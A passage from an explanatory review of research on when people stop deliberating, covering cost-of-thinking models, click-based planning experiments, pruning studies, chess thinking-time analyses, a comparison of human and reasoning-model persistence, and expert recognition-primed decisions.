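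The two results are compatible because they answer different questions. Lin measures the difficulty of deciding when to think relative to the running time of the planning program, which may itself be enormous. Lin's agent also has only one planning program and chooses only whether to keep running it or act on its current plan. Conitzer and Sandholm's agents have to choose which thoughts to have, which makes their problem hard. These agents also have a fixed budget, and Conitzer and Sandholm leave open how hard the problem is when agents can think without limit but each thought reduces their payoff. At least one search problem of that kind is easy, since the searcher in Weitzman's box problem only has to rank the boxes.

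Lin's result doesn't make the exact calculation practical either. The agent may have to solve the whole planning problem before it can tell whether solving it was worthwhile. It also has to divide its time between planning and deciding whether to plan, which, as Lin notes, restarts the regress. Together, these results make it implausible that people or animals calculate exactly when to stop in complicated problems. Rules that work well most of the time remain possible, and Conitzer and Sandholm say their results are not an argument against reasoning about when to reason.

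### Four kinds of cost

Models of stopping define the cost of thinking differently. If the cost is lost time, the bird should simulate an unfamiliar route B only where it could otherwise earn less than 0.38 a second. If it learned to simulate twice as fast, this limit would rise to 0.76. In Lin's model, the cost of time also depends on the situation, so the rover's cost of thinking may be low in calm weather and high as the storm arrives.

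Callaway and colleagues instead subtract a fixed amount from the payoff for each computation. If a simulation subtracts 0.6 however long it takes, the bird should simulate route B in both rich and poor environments, and thinking faster makes no difference. It will stop sooner only if it needs more computations to get the same improvement.

Effort differs from lost time because it may increase as the agent gets tired. It can also stop someone who has nothing else to do, whereas if lost time were the only reason to stop, that person should keep thinking for as long as it might improve the choice. An experimenter could separate the effects of lost time and effort by changing what people can earn elsewhere while keeping the problem the same. People should then change how long they think only if lost time matters to them.

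The fourth kind of cost measures how far a plan departs from what the agent would do by default. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2020), in *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing*, define it as

cost of plan = λ × Σₛ Σₐ π(a given s) × ln[ π(a given s) ÷ π₀(a given s) ]

Here π is the plan, π₀ is the default policy, s ranges over the situations the agent imagines, and λ sets how heavily planning is penalized. The inner sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the plan and the default give every action the same probability. In Ho and colleagues' model, the default policy chooses actions at random, so the penalty grows as the plan becomes more definite about what to do in each situation. The model predicts that people leave details until they matter for the next action. A traveller packing for a flight, for example, has no reason yet to work out the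 way from security to the gate.

For a single choice, the best balance between reward and this cost makes π(a) proportional to π₀(a) × e^(U(a)/λ). Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, give a rule of the same form for active inference, a theory in which agents try to avoid both unwanted outcomes and uncertainty. In their version, the default represents habit. Suppose one of two actions is worth 1 more than the other:

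| How often habit picks the better action | How often the agent picks it if λ = 1 | How often the agent picks it if λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 73% | 98% |
| 10% | 23% | 86% |

An agent with this kind of cost makes its choice only as reliable as is worthwhile, and it has no threshold at which it stops thinking. A strong bad habit can leave it choosing the worse action most of the time. To predict how long people will think, Ho and colleagues must also assume that a plan with a higher cost takes longer to form.

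### Whether a cost can explain anything

A critic may object that a theorist can make almost any behaviour look rational by choosing the right cost. If the bird takes route A without simulating B, the theorist can say that simulating B would have cost it more than 0.76, and if it does simulate B, that the cost was lower. In the card game, an extra cost of 5 points per card turned a shortfall in searching into optimal play. If the cost can also vary freely between people, tasks and moments, no stopping time would count against the theory. The agent's beliefs, which Lipman takes as given, allow the theorist still more freedom, because someone who thinks for a long time might have a low cost or might expect too much from the next thought.

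But a theory that uses the same cost for several choices can be shown to be wrong. Suppose the bird simulates a route when doing so is worth 0.76 but not when it is worth 0.40. The cost of simulating must lie between the two, so the bird should also simulate when doing so is worth 1.20 and act at once when it is worth 0.08. If the bird did the opposite, no single cost could explain its behaviour unless it also misjudged what the simulations were worth.

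Researchers can also measure the value of thinking time or set it themselves. A chess clock makes the value of time partly measurable, and Kira and colleagues changed how much people lost by deciding slowly during their experiment to see whether their thresholds moved. If an experimenter controls what each second is worth, people who think for too long will earn measurably less than they could have.

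Ho and colleagues set their cost parameter, λ, to 0.01 in a simulation and kept that value when they predicted how long 50 people would think before their first move in 50 mazes. The predicted cost of planning explained 12% of the variation between mazes in average thinking time (measured on a logarithmic scale), compared with 0.3% for the number of positions that a standard search program explored. This is a real prediction, though not a very strict one, because the analysis estimated from the same data how much thinking time goes with each unit of cost. It tested which mazes make people think longer, but not whether they stop thinking at the best time.

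## Experiments that make human planning visible

To judge whether someone stopped thinking at the right time, a researcher has to know what they had worked out by then. Thinking time alone does not show this. Someone who pauses for eight seconds at the entrance to a maze may have followed one route to its end or considered the beginnings of six. Their choice of route adds little, because many different trains of thought lead to the same choice. In one of the tasks below, players choose from only eight routes but could examine the steps of those routes in more than 2.7 billion different orders.

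Early researchers asked people to think aloud while planning, but their reports are only loosely connected to the steps they take and are hard to compare with a mathematical model. Later studies mostly inferred people's planning from their moves. Another approach is to hide the information that planning requires, so that people have to uncover it piece by piece.

### Planning with a mouse

In 2022 Frederick Callaway, Bas van Opheusden and colleagues published four experiments of this kind. In the first, the player guides a cartoon spider through a web. The spider makes three moves, and each spot it lands on is worth −10, −5, +5 or +10 points, with equal probability. Before moving the spider, the player can click on spots to uncover their values. Each click represents one step of thought, in which a person imagines a future situation and judges how good it would be. A three-second delay after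 each click represents the time and effort of thinking. Players can click only on spots next to the start or next to one they have already uncovered, and they can stop clicking and move the spider at any time.

The web is small enough for a computer to solve the metalevel decision process exactly. Before any clicks, every route is worth 0 on average. If the first click reveals a loss, the player takes another route and is no worse off. If it reveals 5 or 10, the player gains that much. The first click is therefore worth (0 + 0 + 5 + 10) ÷ 4 = 3.75 points, and no later click can be worth more. A player who would give up more than 3.75 points to avoid a three-second delay should not click.

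Myopic rules do badly here. Suppose the first click reveals +10. No single further click would raise the expected payoff, so a myopic player stops. But each route forks before its last step, so uncovering the next spot and then one branch of the fork would raise the expected payoff by 3.75 points. Those two clicks are worthwhile if each one reduces the payoff by less than about 1.9.

The researchers compared the optimal policy with 48 simpler models, each using one of three search orders. Breadth-first search uncovers the first step of every route before any second step, depth-first search follows one route to its end before starting another, and best-first search continues with whichever route currently looks best. The models could also include any combination of four ways to save effort: stopping once a route looks good enough, stopping once the best route looks sufficiently better than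 the second best, pruning routes that look bad, and ignoring steps beyond a certain depth.

The analysis covered 95 people, who each played 25 webs. They earned 4.9 points more per web than they would have by clicking at random, and 0.9 fewer than the best possible score for the number of clicks they made. The optimal policy best predicted the clicks of 45 people, and some form of best-first search best predicted those of 41. The two are nearly equivalent in this web, especially for a player who finds clicking burdensome, because such a player wants to decide quickly and the route that currently looks best is the most likely to allow that.

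### What made people stop

Both the value of the best route and its lead over the next best should affect when a player stops. Suppose the best route is worth 10, and the next best is worth 5 with its last step still hidden. Uncovering that step might reveal +10 and raise the total to 15, so the click is worth 1.25 points on average. If the next best route is worth −5 instead, the click is worth nothing, because no last step could raise that route to 10. The value of the best route also matters on its own. No route can be worth more than 30, so a player who has found one worth 30 should stop, whatever the next best is worth.

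People responded to both. The researchers estimated how strongly each quantity affected the decision to stop, measuring both in standard deviations so that the effects are comparable:

| | Effect of the best route's value | Effect of its lead over the next best |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.82 | 1.68 |
| Optimal policy | 0.99 | 4.64 |

These numbers are changes in the log odds of stopping, so a lead larger by one standard deviation multiplies the odds by about 5 for people and by about 100 for the optimal policy. People therefore sometimes kept clicking when the best route already had a large lead, or stopped when its lead was still small. Random errors alone would probably not explain this. They should weaken the effects of the lead and of the best route's value by about the same proportion, but people responded to the best route's value almost as strongly as the optimal policy did.

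The experiment tests whether people stopped in the right situations, given how much they clicked. It can't show whether they planned too much or too little overall, because people lost no points for clicking and the researchers inferred how much each person minded the delay from that person's own clicks. Someone who clicked very little therefore counts as finding clicks burdensome, not as having stopped too soon.

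### Adapting to the layout of rewards

In the second experiment, 298 people chose among four separate routes of five steps each. For one group, large gains and losses could occur only at the first step, so the best approach was to uncover the first step of every route. For another group, they occurred only at the last step, so the best approach was to follow one route to its end. The last step was worth +20 with a probability of two thirds and −40 otherwise, and each of the other steps was worth 1 or −1. A player who found +20 had a route worth between 16 and 24, so no other route could be more than 8 points better, and stopping was usually best. For a third group, large values could occur anywhere, and best-first search did well. In each group, people's clicks resembled the search order that suited their layout.

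The third experiment, with 291 people, used the original web again but let players click on any spot at any time. When the values grew larger towards the end of each route, most people started with the last step and worked backwards. When values were equally spread out at every step, the first and second steps were equally informative, but people strongly preferred to begin with the first. They clicked on a spot whose predecessor they had already uncovered 92.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the optimal policy. Searching forwards did them very little harm. The preference may come from ordinary life, where people often have to work forwards from their present situation to find out which others they could reach.

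In the last experiment, 93 people acted as travel agents who had to find a cheap route across an island. To see a city's hotel price, which could be $25, $35, $50 or $100, they had to type the city's name. They looked up cities out of forward order only 7.2% of the time, but did so more often when it was more useful. The optimal policy predicted their searches best once the researchers added a preference for searching forwards. Without that preference, breadth-first search predicted them better than the optimal policy did.

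The optimal policy beat all the simpler models in seven of the eight layouts across the four experiments. One reason may be that it considers every value a hidden step might have when deciding whether to stop, whereas the simpler models consider only averages. A lead of 20 points is safe if each remaining step is worth 1 or −1, but not if one of them might lose 40. The simpler models improved substantially when the researchers gave them stopping rules that take this into account, though the optimal policy still did better in six layouts. Players also had clear instructions, practice and immediate feedback, with much more of each than people have when planning a career or a house move.

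### Learning how much to plan

With a price in points for each click, an experimenter can calculate how much planning is worthwhile without having to infer how much people mind it. He, Jain and Lieder (2022), in *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?*, recruited 208 people to play 35 rounds of a similar game. Each click cost either 1 point or 5. In the high-stakes version, spots were worth −1,000, −100, −50, 50 or 100 points, and in the low-stakes version between −6 and 6. The value of the first click in this table follows from the same reasoning as the 3.75 points above:

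| Stakes | Price of a click | Value of the first click | Average clicks per round | Change over 35 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 160 | 5.58 | Rose |
| High | 1 | 160 | 5.69 | Rose |
| Low | 5 | 2 | 0.64 | Fell |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2.59 | Fell |

When the stakes were high, the price of a click made no detectable difference to how often people clicked. It should have made little difference, because a route of three unchecked steps has a 49% chance of including a loss of 1,000 points, and checking all three steps costs at most 15 points. When the stakes were low, people clicked about four times as often at the lower price.

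In the low-stakes game with the higher price, no click is worth its cost, so the best strategy is never to click. People averaged 0.64 clicks and clicked less as the game went on. The true average was probably closer to zero, because He and colleagues excluded 15 people who never clicked in any round, which is optimal in this version of the game.

People needed many rounds to adjust, so they probably weren't working out the value of each click in advance. This supports the reply to the regress argument that people learn from experience when thinking is worthwhile. He and colleagues fitted eight models of how people might learn. For 137 of the 193 people analysed, the best model was one that gradually strengthened whichever planning habits had worked well, instead of estimating the value of each possible click. Most people's learning also gave no support to the idea that they first decide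 whether to continue and then decide where to click. However, the researchers tested only one version of that idea, and they fitted the models to the number of clicks, not to which spots people clicked.

### Whether clicking changes the planning

These experiments arguably measure looking rather than thinking, since each click reveals new information. The game also shows the whole map and keeps every uncovered value on the screen, so players have little to remember. In ordinary planning, people may stop because they are losing track of what they have worked out, and a click-based game would not capture this. The game cannot support Hunt and colleagues' proposal that planning is a kind of information search, because using clicks to measure planning already assumes that the two are alike.

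Callaway and colleagues acknowledge that making planning visible may alter it. But they argue that people in their first experiment behaved much as people do in planning tasks without clicks, for instance by avoiding routes that begin with a large loss. They also argue that people must have brought their preference for searching forwards from everyday planning, since the game did not reward it.

A better test is to measure the same kind of planning with and without hidden information. In experiments that Mark Ho and colleagues published in 2022, people planned a path around walls on a grid. In one experiment, they could see all the walls while planning and afterwards had to remember where each wall had been. In two others, the walls were invisible until people moved the mouse over them.

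Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, reanalysed these data with a model that adds details to its representation of the grid only when it needs them. The model starts with an almost empty grid and simulates moving towards the goal. Before each step, it checks whether a wall is in the way. If so, it adds the wall and plans a new path from there. It may later forget walls it no longer needs.

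The model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with which walls people remembered, and at 0.88 and 0.95 with which walls they uncovered with the mouse. The same model therefore fits both measures, which is some evidence that hiding the walls did not completely change how people planned. But Chen and colleagues adjusted the model separately for each experiment. People who can't see the walls also have little choice but to discover them along the way, so the hidden version may favour this model. A rival model, in which people choose the most useful set of walls to keep in mind, predicted memory almost as well (0.93) but uncovering much less well (0.65 and 0.74). Neither measure shows whether people stop planning at the same point in both versions.

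The model also avoids a problem with that rival. To calculate exactly which walls are worth including, a person would first have to plan with all of them, so leaving some out afterwards would save no effort. In another experiment, people predicted where a ball would land after falling past obstacles. They tended to remember obstacles that the ball would hit, even if these made no difference to where it landed. People can't know that an obstacle makes no difference until they have imagined the collision.

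### Pruning without clicks

Other studies infer people's planning from their choices alone. In 2012, Quentin Huys and colleagues reported that people pruned sequences of moves at a large loss, even when a larger gain lay beyond it and pruning left them much worse off. Efficient use of time, the reason Sezener and colleagues gave for pruning, poorly explains pruning that loses so much. In the clicking game, people disregarded small losses when they knew that the large values came last, which suggests that they don't prune after every loss.

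A branch may also deserve little thought because it is unlikely. *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* (Sass, Gönner and colleagues, 2025) studied this in 57 adults aged 18 to 35 and 50 aged 65 to 75. Participants flew a spaceship among six planets, gaining or losing fuel at each one, and had three moves per round. For each move, they could go to the next planet, which always worked, or jump to a particular planet further away. Jumps reached their target 90% of the time in some rounds and only 50% in others. When a jump missed, the ship landed on one of the target's two neighbours.

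With one possible result for a move and three for a jump, a complete plan has 4³ = 64 branches. A person who assumes that every jump will succeed has to consider only 2³ = 8. In simulations, this shortcut performed as well as complete planning when jumps were reliable. When they were not, it achieved 89% of the best performance, on a scale where random play counts as 0%. Models with the shortcut explained the choices of both age groups better than models that included every outcome.

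People seemed to use the shortcut equally in both kinds of round, although in the unreliable rounds this meant ignoring outcomes that occur half the time. Sass and colleagues therefore can't tell whether people prune because they have weighed the effort against the likely loss or because each branch looks improbable. People did start sooner when jumps were unreliable, which would make sense if they were saving some of their effort, since a plan made before an unreliable jump may be useless afterwards.

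Older adults took about as long as younger adults to make their first move, roughly eight seconds, but according to the model they planned only about 1.5 steps ahead, compared with 2.2 for younger adults. Two people can therefore think for the same time but plan to different depths. But the model fitted older adults less well, so they may have been using a strategy the researchers did not consider.

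### Planning as far as the problem requires

*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people traced a path with a finger through a grid on their phones. The path had to collect every gem without visiting any point twice. They had 60 seconds for each of 90 puzzles and scored more for finishing sooner. Always heading for the nearest gem solved some puzzles but led to a dead end in others, where people had to plan the order of up to eight gems.

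The researchers compared people's paths, up to the point where they first turned back, with those of eight planning programs that looked between one and eight gems ahead. In each group of puzzles, the program that looked just far enough ahead to solve them was most often the best match. A planner that adjusted its depth to each group in this way also described people better than any planner with a fixed depth.

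This doesn't require people to know in advance how far they need to plan. They could look one gem ahead, then two, then three, and stop at the first plan that seems to work, which would be a form of satisficing. Or they might judge the difficulty from a quick look at the whole grid. Eluchans and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations. When the researchers allowed for random errors, the adjustable planner was no longer clearly better than one that always looked eight gems ahead. The analysis included only the 65 of 160 recruits who attempted at least 80 puzzles, and they may have been unusually keen on planning.

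### When a plan includes looking

Kryven and colleagues studied planning and looking together in a maze task where people search for a hidden exit. In two experiments, with 116 and 100 people, they compared an ideal planner with several planners that take shortcuts and with rules that consider only the next room. They designed the mazes in the second experiment so that the next-room rules gave no basis for choosing where to go first. People still showed preferences, and models that plan ahead predicted these preferences better than the next-room rules did.

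But people did not plan like the ideal planner. One maze in the first experiment had two rooms of equal size at equal distances from the start. One room was compact, so an exit in it would be close to the doorway, and the other was long. Suppose the exit is equally likely to be in either room, and each room is 5 steps from the start and 10 from the other. Once a person reaches the right room, the exit is on average 1 step further in the compact room and 3 in the long one. Starting with the compact room then takes an average of 5 + ½ × 1 + ½ × (10 + 3) = 12 steps, and starting with the long room takes 5 + ½ × 3 + ½ × (10 + 1) = 12. The ideal planner therefore has no preference, but about 70% of people went to the compact room first.

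A planner that gives less weight to what lies beyond the next room would do the same. Multiplying the later part of each sum by 0.8 gives totals of 10.7 for the compact room and 10.9 for the long one. This discount can represent a limited planning horizon, as if the person had a 20% chance of ending the plan at each further room. People whose choices showed less discounting also took longer over their first move and less time over later ones, as they would if they had planned further ahead at the start. But the differences were small, at most about half a second for the first move. Some other models, including one in which people misjudge probabilities, also fitted well, and Kryven and colleagues do not pick one as the best.

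### Giving up on hard problems

In all these tasks, a person who stops planning can still act on the best plan so far, but with a puzzle that has one right answer, stopping early may mean giving up. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compares how long people and reasoning models spend on successful and failed attempts. Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before answering. The paper measures people's attempts in seconds and the models' in units of text.

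The main comparison uses 400 visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule and draw the result on a grid. The models tended to produce longer reasoning on puzzles that took people longer. But on the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than their successful ones. A set of questions about everyday physical and social situations showed a similar difference, though the result for people alone was not statistically significant. In a third task, on logical relations, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately.

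Different stopping rules could produce these patterns even among equally skilled solvers. If a solver stops only after finding an answer or reaching a 20-minute limit, every failure lasts 20 minutes and every success is shorter. If a solver gives up after two minutes without progress but continues while making progress, failures are short and successes can be long. People seem closer to the second kind of solver, but not all gave up early. Among failed human attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 changes to the grid, and the slowest quarter had a median of 79.

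These comparisons don't show that people would have solved the puzzles they failed if they had persisted. More able or more motivated people might both work longer and succeed more often, and the data don't identify which attempts came from the same person. Each of the six models, all released in 2025, also made only one attempt per puzzle, so the analysis compares different models on the same puzzle, not repeated attempts by one model.

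A long failure isn't necessarily a mistake either, since the solver has to decide whether to continue before knowing how the attempt will end. Wang proposes having a model attempt the same problem repeatedly, with a random limit each time on how much it can write. If accuracy keeps rising with the limit, some long failures may be worth accepting for the additional successes. If accuracy levels off while the attempts keep getting longer, the model is stopping too late. People could be tested the same way with random time limits.

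## Thinking time in chess and expert judgement outside the laboratory

Most people in the planning experiments had only just learned their task, whereas many chess players have practised for years. Researchers can judge whether a chess player stopped thinking at a good time, because the clock shows how long each move took and computer programs that play far better than any person can estimate how good the move was. Players also have a reason to limit their thinking, since a player whose clock runs out loses the game.

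### More thought where it helps more

Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed about 12.5 million games from the website Lichess. They used the chess program Stockfish to estimate how much thinking could help in each position. A search to depth 1, which looks only at the position straight after each possible move, stands in for a first impression. A search to depth 15, which is enough for Stockfish to play better than a grandmaster, stands in for the truth. The benefit of thinking is then

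ΔU = U(best move) − U(move that looks best at depth 1)

where U is the chance of winning after a move, judged by the deep search. In one position, the shallow search recommends taking a pawn with the queen. The deep search finds that this allows a rook sacrifice followed by checkmate, and that offering to exchange queens prevents it, so thinking is worth a lot. Where both searches choose the same move, the benefit is zero.

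Players thought longer when the benefit was larger, in all 11 time limits studied. In games with ten minutes per player, average thinking time rose by about 6.7 seconds as the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4 (40 percentage points in the chance of winning). In one-minute games it rose by about 0.67 seconds, the same share of the clock. The relationship was somewhat stronger in better players. This was still true when the researchers replaced the shallow search with a program trained to imitate weaker players, so the difference isn't only due to better players having first impressions closer to Stockfish's.

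Players can't know how much thinking will help before they do it, so Russek and colleagues also calculated an expected benefit, treating the result of the deep search as uncertain. Suppose two moves seem to give winning chances of 55% and 50%, and deeper thought would shift each estimate by an amount with a standard deviation of 10 points. Thinking then improves the player's winning chances by about 3.5 points on average, including the cases where it only confirms the first choice. This measure predicted thinking times better than the actual benefit did, and players took longer when it was high even in positions where the actual benefit was zero. But the researchers set the uncertainty about each move by how far the two searches disagreed, so the calculation still assumes that players know how wrong their first impressions are, though not in which direction.

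### What a second on the clock is worth

A chess player is trying to win before the clock runs out, so the average rate of reward, which foragers can use, is the wrong price for time. Russek and colleagues measured the price from the results of games. They calculated V(T, U), the share of games that players won from positions of value U with T seconds left. Spending t seconds to improve the position by ΔU is worthwhile if

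V(T − t, U + ΔU) ≥ V(T, U)

Suppose that using a fraction f of the remaining time lowers the chance of winning by f². If thinking leads to a better move that raises the chance of winning by 1 percentage point, it justifies using up to 10% of the remaining time. An improvement four times as large, 4 points, justifies only twice as much time, up to 20%. These limits are 30 and 60 seconds with 300 seconds left, and 6 and 12 seconds with 60 seconds left.

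The measured cost of thinking had roughly this shape, growing faster than in proportion to the time spent and being larger when little time was left. Players' thinking times were consistent with such a cost, because they rose less and less steeply as the benefit of thinking grew and were longer in games with more time. This is a stricter test than choosing a cost to fit the behaviour, since the researchers measured the cost without using thinking times.

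However, the test covers only the general pattern. To predict thinking times, Russek and colleagues had to assume how long people take to find a move, so they multiplied Stockfish's search times by 20,000. Their calculation implies that players should speed up as their clocks run down, but players responded less to the remaining time than it implies and were slowest when they had a moderate amount left. The curve may also flatten for a reason unrelated to the clock. In many tasks, people take longer when there are more options or the choice is harder, but each increase adds less time than the one before.

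These results show how players divide their time across moves, but not whether they spend too much time overall. A player who took twice as long as they should over every move would still think longest where thinking helped most.

### Why slower moves can be worse

Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, found that professional chess players' slower moves tended to be worse, though they might be expected to be better if players think longer where it helps more. They studied about 215,000 moves from 3,600 face-to-face games between professionals, leaving out each player's first 15 moves because players often know these by heart. They compared moves by the same player in the same game, and counted a move as good if it was the one Stockfish ranked best.

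In games with at least two hours per player, players were 1.8 percentage points less likely to play the best move for each extra minute they spent thinking. In blitz games, where players typically had three minutes plus two seconds per move, they were about 0.9 points less likely for each extra second. These figures control for how much time the player had left, how many positions the chess engine Stockfish had to examine, and how much better the best move was than the second best. The chance of playing the best move fell steadily from the quickest tenth of moves to the slowest, so a few obvious moves don't explain the result. The result also held when the researchers used other measures of difficulty, including some from a program trained to predict human moves.

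In *Complex decisions* (2026), a news release from Sunde's university, LMU Munich, Sunde says that "somebody who thinks for longer will make worse decisions" when measurable difficulty is held constant. This is misleading if it suggests that thinking longer causes worse decisions, because players choose when to stop and tend to stop early when they have already found a good move.

A player might see a clear plan within five seconds in 60 of 100 positions that Stockfish rates as equally difficult, perhaps because each resembles a position from an earlier game. In the other 40, no plan would stand out.

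| | 60 clear positions | 40 unclear positions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the best move after 5 seconds | 90% | 40% |
| Chance of the best move after 30 more seconds | 92% | 60% |
| What the player does | Moves at once | Thinks for 30 more seconds |

The player finds the best move 90% of the time when moving quickly and only 60% of the time when moving slowly. The slow moves come in unclear positions, where thinking raises the share of best moves by 20 percentage points, while in clear positions it would add only 2. The player therefore spends time where it helps most, as Russek and colleagues found. If the player always moved after five seconds, the overall share of best moves would fall from 78% to 70%.

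Controlling for difficulty doesn't solve this problem, because the controls measure how hard a position is for a program or for people in general, not how clear it is to a particular player on a particular day. One control, the difference in value between the best move and the second best, is also a poor guide to the value of thinking. When an opponent has just captured a queen and the only good reply is to recapture, the difference is large, but the player needs little thought to find the move.

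Sunde and colleagues explain their result mainly by differences in how hard positions seem to the player. They relate it to the model by Fudenberg and colleagues, in which quick choices tend to be better because the agent doesn't know in advance how much the options differ. The professional games are consistent with that model but, like slow errors in the laboratory, are weak evidence about which stopping rule people follow.

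### What happens when players have less time

To test whether thinking less would help, researchers need thinking time to vary for reasons other than the player's own view of the position. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, compared 20 grandmasters' slow and fast games at the same tournaments in 1998 and 1999, matching each fast game with a slow game between the same two opponents. Players had about three minutes per move in the slow games and 7.5 seconds in the fast ones. Compared with the best move a chess program could find, their moves lost an average of 0.20 pawns in the slow games and 0.38 in the fast ones, where one pawn is the advantage of having an extra pawn. Eighteen of the 20 players did worse in the fast games.

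Vidulich and Tsang also studied 11 world championship matches, in which players had to complete their first 40 moves within 150 minutes. From move 21 onwards, moves that took almost no time were generally better than slower ones, in line with the results for professionals. The exception was moves 36 to 40, when players were often about to run out of time and their fast moves became much worse. After move 40, players received another hour, and they slowed down and made better moves.

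Players may run short of time partly because they have reached harder positions. But they received the extra hour after a fixed number of moves, whatever the position, so difficulty is less likely to explain the improvement that followed. It seems that world champions could tell when a quick move was safe, and that they played worse when the clock forced them to move quickly anyway.

### Whether players think for too long

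Thinking longer about a chess move can improve it but isn't always worthwhile, because the player may need the time later. *A Check for Rational Inattention* (Howard, 2023) tests whether players balance these effects as the economic theory of rational inattention predicts. In this theory, people make mistakes because their attention is limited, but they divide that attention in the best possible way. If the theory holds for chess, players should stop thinking about a move when the better position they could find with another second would raise their chance of winning by as much as having one second less on the clock would lower it.

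Howard used the results of online games to estimate how much a lost second hurts a player, much as Russek and colleagues did. To estimate the benefit of thinking, he matched moves by the same player, at the same point in the game and with a similar evaluation, from games with different time limits. Suppose a player spends two seconds longer on such moves when the time limit is longer, and the resulting positions are better by 0.4 percentage points. Each extra second of thought then improves the position by 0.2 percentage points on average. Because the different time limits cause the extra thought, this comparison avoids the problem in the table above, provided the matched positions are equally hard.

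In games of 30 seconds, one minute and five minutes per player, the benefit of thinking for another second was only about half the loss from using up that second. Howard roughly estimates that players in these games thought for 40% too long. The five-minute result is uncertain because it is not statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Since thinking has diminishing returns, the method is likely to overstate the benefit of the last second, so the players may have exceeded the best thinking time by more than 40%.

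The weakest players were furthest from balancing the gains and losses of thinking longer. In the fastest games, their last second of thought lost them three to six times as much as it gained. For the strongest fifth of players, Howard could not detect any departure from the best use of time. Players also sped up too little when their clocks were low, especially in games of three minutes or less. This resembles the pattern suggested earlier for buying information.

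A warning beep on Lichess provides a way to see whether people can do better. In one-minute games, it sounds when a player has ten seconds left. After the beep, players moved faster and their mistakes grew by about 0.37 pawns, with weaker players reacting more strongly. Howard argues that the beep helps because the time saved is worth more than the quality lost, but he can't rule out that it makes some players hurry too much. Researchers shouldn't judge stopping by the quality of single decisions, because a player can make worse moves and still have a better chance of winning the game.

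Howard's finding is consistent with the evidence from grandmasters. Extra time improved moves in both cases, but for weaker players in fast games the improvement was too small to justify the time. Howard's data included only games that somebody had later reviewed with a computer, so the players were probably keener than average. People who care less about chess may divide their time less well.

### What expertise changes

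Better players may be better partly because they plan further ahead. How far someone plans is hard to measure in chess because the game is so complicated, so Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) used a simpler one. Players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. The researchers fitted a model of tree search to people's moves and found that planning depth increased with expertise, both in the laboratory and among people playing on their phones.

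Since the 1970s, psychologists have argued that experienced chess players remember thousands of familiar groups of pieces, along with the moves that tend to suit them. This knowledge could let a player judge an imagined position quickly, and so plan further ahead without thinking for longer.

Expertise therefore has two opposite effects on the value of computation. An expert's first idea is usually better, which leaves less to gain from further thought, but each step of an expert's thinking also reveals more. Theory alone doesn't determine whether experts should think more or less overall, but they should be better at telling which positions deserve thought. In two studies cited by Vidulich and Tsang, stronger players' thinking times varied more from move to move, which fits this prediction.

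### Acting on the first workable idea

Gary Klein, whose studies of fire commanders appeared at the start of this account, puts much more weight on recognition. In his recognition-primed decision model, an experienced commander sees a fire as one of a familiar kind, and this brings a typical action to mind. The commander imagines carrying it out and, if nothing seems likely to go wrong, acts without looking for alternatives. Otherwise, the commander adjusts the action or considers the next one that comes to mind.

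Klein and Wright (2016), in *Macrocognition*, report that this model accounted for 80% to 90% of firefighters' decisions, and that other teams found support for it among military leaders and managers of offshore oil platforms. They argue that nobody could have discovered it in a laboratory, because it depends on 10 to 20 years of experience. But the early studies relied heavily on interviews after the event, and people may forget options they considered only briefly. Klein also counts a choice as a decision even if the person never thought of an alternative, which tends to raise the share of decisions in which people considered only one option.

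Chess allows a more controlled test. In 1988, Roberta Calderwood, Klein and Beth Crandall compared three chess masters with three weaker players. The weaker players made poorer moves in fast games than in slow ones, but the masters did not, which suggested that masters rely mainly on recognition. With only six players, the evidence is weak. The expert who rated the moves also found no difference between the two groups in the slow games, although the masters should have won almost all of them. The ratings may therefore have been too crude to detect a decline in the masters' moves when they hurried.

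Researchers have also disagreed about how much worse Garry Kasparov played when he faced several masters or grandmasters at once. His performance rating fell from 2750 in single games to 2646 in simultaneous ones. Some researchers considered this drop small, given how little time he had for each move. But a gap of 100 points means that the stronger player should win about 64% of the time, and the lower rating would have ranked Kasparov, then the best player in the world, around 60th.

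In a 2012 experiment, Jerad Moxley and colleagues gave players five minutes to choose a move in each of several positions while thinking aloud. The stronger players chose the first move they had mentioned in 73% of easy positions but only 22% of difficult ones. Their final choices were better than their first ideas, especially in difficult positions. So an expert's first idea is often good enough, but deliberation still helps with hard problems. Because the players had no reason to hurry, the experiment doesn't show what they would have done if they had needed to save time.

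Experts outside chess also seem to switch between acting on recognition and deliberating. Vidulich and Tsang describe surgeons who slow down when they meet something unexpected, turning off music or asking colleagues to stop talking. After birds disabled an airliner's engines over New York in 2009, its captain considered several options in less than four minutes before landing on the Hudson River, a manoeuvre he had never practised in a simulator. In one study, training fire commanders to think about goals, consequences and risks made them more likely to plan before acting, without slowing their response to unexpected events.

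### Recognition as a stopping rule

In Klein's account, the stopping rule is to act on the first idea that passes a mental check. This is a form of satisficing in which recognition determines which option comes first. Researchers can express this rule in the formal models and use them to work out when it would be a good one.

Suppose a fire commander thinks of a standard way to attack a fire. The attack is worth 90 points if it works and 0 if it fails, and there is a 10% chance that some feature of the building will make it fail. Pulling back is worth 50 points. Attacking at once is therefore worth 81 points on average. If imagining the attack first would reveal any such problem, the commander could attack when it would work and pull back when it wouldn't. That would average 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 = 86 points, which is 5 more than attacking at once.

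Once the attack has passed the check, the commander could evaluate a different one. Suppose the alternative seems to be worth about 70, with a standard deviation of 15. It is unlikely to be better than 90, so evaluating it would gain only about 0.6 points on average. If the fire does 2 points of damage during each of these steps, the commander should check the first idea and then act on it, as Klein describes.

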